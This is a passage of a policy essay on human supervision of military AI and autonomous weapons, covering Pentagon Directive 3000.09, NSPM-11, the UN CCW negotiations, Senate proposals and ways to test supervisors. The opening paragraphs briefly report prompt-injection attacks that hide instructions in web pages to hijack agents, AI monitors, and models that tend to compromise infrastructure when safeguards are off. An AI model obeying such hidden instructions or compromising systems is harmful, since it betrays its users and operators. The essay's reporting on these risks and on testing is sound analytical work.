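Some people try to hijack commercial agents by hiding instructions in web pages or files. Anthropic reports that none of 720 such attacks by an outside testing company succeeded against its newest models in auto mode. However, the testers had developed the attacks against an older model, and only 0.09 per cent succeeded with the extra safeguards off, so the result shows little about how much the monitor adds. In war, an enemy would keep adapting its attacks to the system in use.

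The legal duties also differ. The law of war requires attackers to take precautions to protect civilians, whichever tools they use, while a company can often decide how much of its code a person must read. Agents can still cause legal trouble, and after the Medicare incident the Australian government sought urgent advice on whether anyone had committed an offence.

Agents are much easier to test than weapons. Anthropic could show a dangerous command to more than a thousand people without running it, whereas no navy can stage a thousand realistic missile attacks on a destroyer. But software tests can cause harm, as one did in the Hugging Face incident, and their results may not apply in other settings. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It later found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they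 ran with the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT. The Pentagon would therefore need to test Agent Network with the safeguards, data and connections that each command will use.

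## What governments require of human supervisors

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons or with AI agents that propose targets, but the general law of war covers their use. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) summarises attackers' main duties, which are to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them. Governments disagree about how much a supervisor must do to meet these duties when software does most of the targeting.

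### Three standards

Pentagon Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...", as the Congressional Research Service explains. This judgment concerns how, when, where and why to use a weapon, so it does not have to cover each attack. In a 2018 white paper, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term because the right level differs between weapons, types of warfare and even the functions of a single weapon.

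Campaigners and many states want "meaningful human control" of weapons. They have not agreed on a definition, but they generally want a person to understand and be able to limit what a weapon will do in its actual surroundings. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition, considers an adequate understanding of a system's effects a key component of this control. It would ban weapons that people cannot meaningfully control and all autonomous weapons that target people.

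Since 2022, British policy has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This involvement can mean watching a weapon in real time or setting its limits beforehand. UN negotiators have used a similar phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control". According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair of the UN talks asked delegates whether this phrase meant that people could sometimes exercise control before a weapon selects its target.

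The campaign group Human Rights Watch said in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) that how control is described matters more than the term used for it. The three terms leave much undecided when applied to particular cases.

### A missile salvo and a list of buildings

Suppose eight fast missiles approach a ship together and the crew has 13 seconds to decide. An officer who needs 10 seconds per missile can approve only one shot, so the captain switches the ship's defences to automatic.

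In another case, software proposes 1,000 buildings to bomb. One of ten reviewers must approve each target, but their commander wants the list finished in an hour, which leaves an average of 36 seconds for each building. The table gives the likely verdict under each standard.

| Standard | Ship on automatic | 36-second reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate levels of human judgment | Acceptable if the weapon is tested, the crew trained and the captain careful | Unclear, because the standard sets no minimum |
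| Context-appropriate control | Acceptable with suitable limits set beforehand | Probably too little, because there is time for more |
| Meaningful human control | Acceptable if the crew understand what the weapon will hit | Too little, unless the targets are very easy to check |

The standards mostly agree about the ship. Even the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which wants stricter rules than most governments, would let autonomous weapons attack objects that are military by nature. It counts missiles among them in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026).

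The verdicts would differ if the ship's identification equipment had failed without the crew's knowledge, as happened aboard the Gettysburg, while friendly jets were returning. The crew would lack meaningful control because they could not anticipate what the weapon would attack, even though they could switch it off. It is less clear that they would fall short of the American standard, because the weapon's design, the crew's training and the captain's decision could all have been reasonable given the information available.

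The rules for autonomous weapons hardly apply to software that only recommends targets. Directive 3000.09 does not cover autonomous systems that are not weapons, and the UN text covers only weapons that can identify, select and attack a target without an operator's intervention.

According to a United Nations transcript, the UN chair tried to clarify where this line falls by distinguishing two cases. In the first, the people planning an attack "have themselves determined" a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation. In the second, the weapon chooses targets from within a class, which makes it autonomous for the purposes of the text. The distinction is sensible for a weapon, but it does not settle whether a reviewer who approves software's suggestion in 36 seconds has determined the target.

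### What Directive 3000.09 demands

The Pentagon issued its directive on autonomous weapons in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Most of the directive's requirements concern what people do before a battle. It does not ban these weapons or require a human in the loop.

| Stage | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| Design | Commanders and operators can exercise appropriate judgment, and trained operators can readily understand the controls. |
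| Testing | The weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. Its attacks stay within the intended time and area. |
| Senior review | Three senior officials approve the weapon before formal development, and three approve it before fielding. |
| Training | Commanders and operators learn what the weapon can do, how it works and where it fails. |

If a weapon cannot keep an attack within the intended limits, it must end the attack or get an operator's input before continuing. This requirement would help with a drone that has lost track of its position over a city, but much less with a ship under missile attack, because the crew may have no time to respond and the ship may be hit if the engagement ends.

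A weapon must also be tested again if the way it operates changes, for instance through machine learning. Without this rule, soldiers could use a different version of the weapon from the one engineers tested.

The policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both senior reviews, joined by the research chief before development and the acquisition chief before fielding. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the process for an urgent military need, although a recent law requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver. The directive also exempts from these reviews supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks by missiles and other objects. The extra review therefore applies mainly to newer uses of autonomy, while familiar defensive weapons must still meet the other requirements.

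The directive's main weakness for operators is that it sets no figures for how many weapons one person may supervise, how long a decision should take or what score a trained operator must reach. The Pentagon could require each programme to set its own figures and test crews against them, since a single figure for all weapons would make little sense. Without such figures, a reviewer has to judge whether training is "adequate" from course records, which in Patriot's case showed mainly that crews had completed their drills.

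### An update nobody has published

On 5 June 2026, President Trump issued a memorandum on AI in national security, according to EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that.

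The deadline was 3 September 2026, but the Pentagon does not seem to have published an update. It may have missed the deadline or changed the directive without publishing the new version. By law, it must inform the defence committees in Congress within 30 days of changing the directive, so they may know of an update that the public has not seen.

The memorandum requires the update to respect the chain of command. It also requires AI systems to be "controllable", which suggests what else the update might contain. A system is controllable if people can monitor its operation and outcomes and take corrective action. This definition fits a human on the loop better than a human in the loop. On a loose reading, a supervisor who notices a mistaken strike after it has harmed people, and then prevents the next one, has taken corrective action.

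NSPM-11 also orders a training curriculum and standard methods for testing national-security AI, both within 120 days. These could matter more to supervisors than the wording of the directive, if the curriculum teaches how particular systems fail. A general course on AI would prepare them less well than the long practice on one weapon that Hawley recommends.

### A targeting doctrine that looks ahead

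The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, foresees AI starting actions while people monitor it. The Pentagon did not announce the revision, which became public through a Bloomberg report that NDTV carried. The doctrine also says that the speed of future war and the progress of adversaries "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

The doctrine warns against over-reliance on AI, and an appendix reminds readers that automation does not replace human thinking. The doctrine also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines for decisions shaped by AI, but does not provide them. An officer who wanted to know how much checking is enough would therefore have to look elsewhere, perhaps in the overdue directive.

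The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This is compatible with the doctrine, because the statement describes current practice and the doctrine describes a possible future. It is also compatible with Phalanx, which can fire by itself but follows older software rules that the Pentagon may not count as AI. But the Pentagon decides which decisions are "critical" enough to need a person, and a statement to a journalist does not bind commanders as a directive would.

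More automation could also improve some reviews. Targeting experts told Bloomberg that software might check each proposed target against public sources such as Google Maps and flag anything odd for a person to examine. Such a check could have caught the error in Belgrade if the source had shown the embassy's new address.

### Whether a supplier can refuse

The Pentagon has used Anthropic's AI tools on classified networks and in operations against Iran, but the two fell out over how much a person must decide. According to the Bloomberg report, the company insisted that its technology was not yet reliable enough for what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called "fully autonomous weapons", and that people should make the final decision to use force. That position is stricter than Directive 3000.09, which allows such weapons if they pass its tests and reviews.

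A supplier has reasons to set such limits, because it knows how its model fails and may be the only party that knows which uses it has never tested. But officials, unlike a company's executives, answer to voters and courts for how a country fights. A commander also needs to know that a tool will still work halfway through an operation.

NSPM-11 favours the government on this point, though it does not name Anthropic. It orders agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that American forces depend on, prevent its use, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must also end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies. They may grant exceptions of up to a year.

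The concern about losing a tool is strongest when a company could switch it off during a war. It is weaker when a company says before signing that it will not supply a model for a particular use, since the Pentagon can then look for another supplier. Finding one may be hard if only a few companies make models that are good enough. A right to use the model for any lawful purpose would not make it reliable, so the Pentagon would still have to test it.

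### What Congress may add

The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed putting much of the Pentagon's policy into law. It finished its draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June 2026, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the main provisions. The bill would keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but specify that autonomous weapons and military AI must:

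1. allow operators to supervise them,
2. give people a way to intervene or end an action,
3. have fail-safes that allow manual control,
4. supply enough data for people to monitor them, and
5. keep records of the data and logic behind each selection of a target.

The records could help investigators find out whether a mistake began with a sensor, a setting or a person. The bill would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If 30 batteries pooled their reports of near misses, they would learn of a fault much sooner than one battery could alone.

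How the supervision requirement would apply to a drone built to keep operating after jamming cuts its radio link is unclear. If "allow" means that supervision must be possible throughout a flight, such drones could become unlawful. If supervision must be possible only while the link works, the rule would have little effect where jamming is common.

None of the five requirements sets a minimum time to decide, such as the five seconds that Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed. The Pentagon's testing office would have to check that weapons work against enemies who adapt, but this year's Pentagon budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

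The committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons, and its bill would create a command much like the planned Autonomous Warfare Command. The bill would impose one absolute ban, on using these technologies for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The committee left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal for a separate ban on using AI to choose targets for nuclear weapons. The rules would take effect only if both houses of Congress agreed on them.

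### How the UN wording changed

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. From 2024 to 2026, a group of governmental experts prepared the wording for a possible instrument. The group worked by consensus, so any of the convention's 128 member states could block the text.

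The provisions on human control became less strict over those three years.

| Draft | Provisions on human control |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | Bans the use of autonomous weapons that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement |
| December 2025 | Calls such judgement and control "needed" for compliance with international law, without a separate ban |
| July 2026 | Keeps a requirement for human judgement and control, but no longer restricts attacks to objects that are military by nature |
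| September 2026, adopted | Requires control and human judgment for compliance with the law of war, but drops references to predictability and reliability |

The November 2024 wording comes from Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), is the most useful of these on what a supervisor might have to do. Under this draft, states should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. They should be able to deactivate a weapon in time or have it deactivate itself, and the weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without human involvement. Commanders and operators would also need training and controls they can understand.

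These measures would restrict both the ten drones reportedly sent towards Bakhmut and an Aegis ship in automatic mode. The ship's crew could probably comply by limiting automatic fire to fast, incoming objects and to a few minutes. The drones were reportedly ordered to destroy everything, which would probably violate the measures.

The December draft also called for states to prevent and reduce automation bias "as much as possible", without specifying how. A state could claim to comply by running a training course, although such training seems to do little to reduce omission errors. At least one delegation still defended this provision in the final week of talks, according to a United Nations transcript.

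In the last days of the negotiations, delegates replaced "human judgement and control" with "control and human judgment". In *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Human Rights Watch had asked negotiators to attach "human" to both words. The order matters because "human" can now be read as applying only to "judgment", so a state could argue that a limit built into the software counts as control. Greece preferred the earlier wording but told the meeting it could accept the change because the text made clear that humans exercise the control, according to a United Nations transcript.

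Turkey put on record a narrower reading, in which the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control of a weapon at every phase of its use. The point about constant control is reasonable, since no crew could directly control every shot against a salvo, but it does not imply that little control is enough at every phase.

Removing the wording on predictability and reliability may matter more. The ICRC had called that wording essential, along with a ban on weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit. A captain who switches on an automatic mode controls what follows only to the extent that the weapon's behaviour is predictable. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch blames "certain states, including Russia and the United States" for weakening the text. It says negotiators also cut references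 to explainability, traceability, design and ethics.

### Arguments over a treaty

Human Rights Watch counted 76 states that supported negotiating binding rules on autonomous weapons by September 2026. With Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, it argues in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that states should act before these weapons become entrenched in military practice. Austria made a different argument at a preparatory meeting, warning that separate national interpretations could undermine the law. A transcript of the meeting is in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

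The ICRC thinks a treaty should go beyond existing law in at least two ways. The ICRC would ban autonomous weapons that target people, because it finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which they would not endanger civilians and soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It would also allow autonomous weapons to target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, because the use of other objects can change. A bus carrying soldiers in the morning may be a lawful target, but it could be full of civilians when the weapon finds it in the afternoon.

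These rules have the considerable advantage of requiring much less interpretation than the words "meaningful" or "appropriate". Before launching a weapon, a supervisor can check whether its target profile includes people or buses. However, a state would have to give up some lawful attacks, for example on armed fighters in an area that civilians have left.

Russia sees no convincing argument for new restrictions. It told the preparatory meeting that existing law applies in full and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. It accepts that human control helps to ensure compliance with the law, but wants each state to choose the form of that control. Each state would then set its own test, so no state could easily accuse another of having too little control.

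The United States has also opposed a new binding instrument because it considers existing law sufficient, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint. In a 2018 paper, it argued that automated targeting can make attacks more accurate and reduce the risk to civilians. This may be right for some weapons, but it is a stronger argument against a complete ban than against rules on use, since limiting where or how long a weapon operates would not make it less accurate.

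China supports developing rules within the convention and wants consensus on each step, but its position on what to ban is narrow. In a 2022 working paper, it described unacceptable autonomous weapons as lethal, free of human control throughout their task, impossible to stop once started, indiscriminate, and able to learn beyond what people expect. If a weapon must have all five characteristics to be banned, almost none would be, since adding an off switch would exempt it.

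A treaty would also be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but an automatic mode is a setting that a crew can change in seconds, and a software update can change what a weapon attacks. This is less of a problem for the blinding-laser protocol because it bans a kind of weapon rather than a way of supervising one. A treaty could still give officers and lawyers a clear rule to cite when someone proposes a bad order, even if foreign inspectors never saw the settings.

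### Two more years

The convention's members met in Geneva for a review conference from 16 to 20 November 2026. They agreed that a group of experts would spend two years developing an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, Anews reports. They did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty, although 163 states had supported a call for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before.

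The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. The new mandate goes further than the previous one, which required only elements of an instrument. But states that oppose a binding treaty can still block one, and two more years alone will not change their positions. National rules will therefore probably determine what supervisors must do until at least late 2028.

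### Whether anyone can measure control

Any of the three standards would be more useful if an examiner could tell whether a crew met it. Time is easiest to measure, because software can log when a target appeared and when someone approved it. A very short review is good evidence of too little checking, but a long review is weaker evidence of adequate checking, because reviewers who know that review time counts can wait before they click.

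Examiners can also measure workload by the number of requests a person handles and the share of time they are busy. A starting point is the finding that operators did worse when they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. But an average over a shift could hide the minute in which seven jammed drones needed help at once, so examiners should measure the busiest minutes and ideally create them in an exercise.

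Understanding is harder to measure, but Endsley developed a way to do it. Experimenters stop a simulation without warning, blank the screens and ask people what is happening. An examiner could ask a Patriot crew which mode their battery is in and what will happen if someone orders the launchers to ready. If someone had asked this in 2003, a wrong answer could have exposed the danger before a pilot died. The technique works only in exercises, and a crew that answers well in calm conditions may do worse under attack.

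The most direct test is to plant false targets and count how many the reviewers reject. If they reject 90 of 100, their true rejection rate probably lies between 83 and 94 per cent. Examiners could repeat the test at different speeds. Suppose reviewers catch 90 per cent of wrong targets when they have ten minutes per target, but only 40 per cent when they have 36 seconds. If 20 of 1,000 proposed buildings are wrong, the slower review would let about 2 through and the faster one about 12. The commander would then know roughly how many more wrong targets would be approved under an hour's deadline.

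A test like this could give "appropriate" a definite meaning without changing the word. The Pentagon could set a minimum share of planted errors that supervisors must catch in planned strikes, and a different minimum for ship defence, where crews would face simulated salvos with a friendly jet among the missiles. The results would still overstate how well supervisors catch errors, because examiners can plant only the kinds of error they have thought of.

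Governments are unlikely to share their human supervisors' test scores with one another. A navy that published how often its crews mistake a jet for a missile would show an enemy how to approach its ships. Testing is therefore more promising for national policy than for a treaty. Under a treaty, states might at most agree to run the tests and confirm that they had done so.
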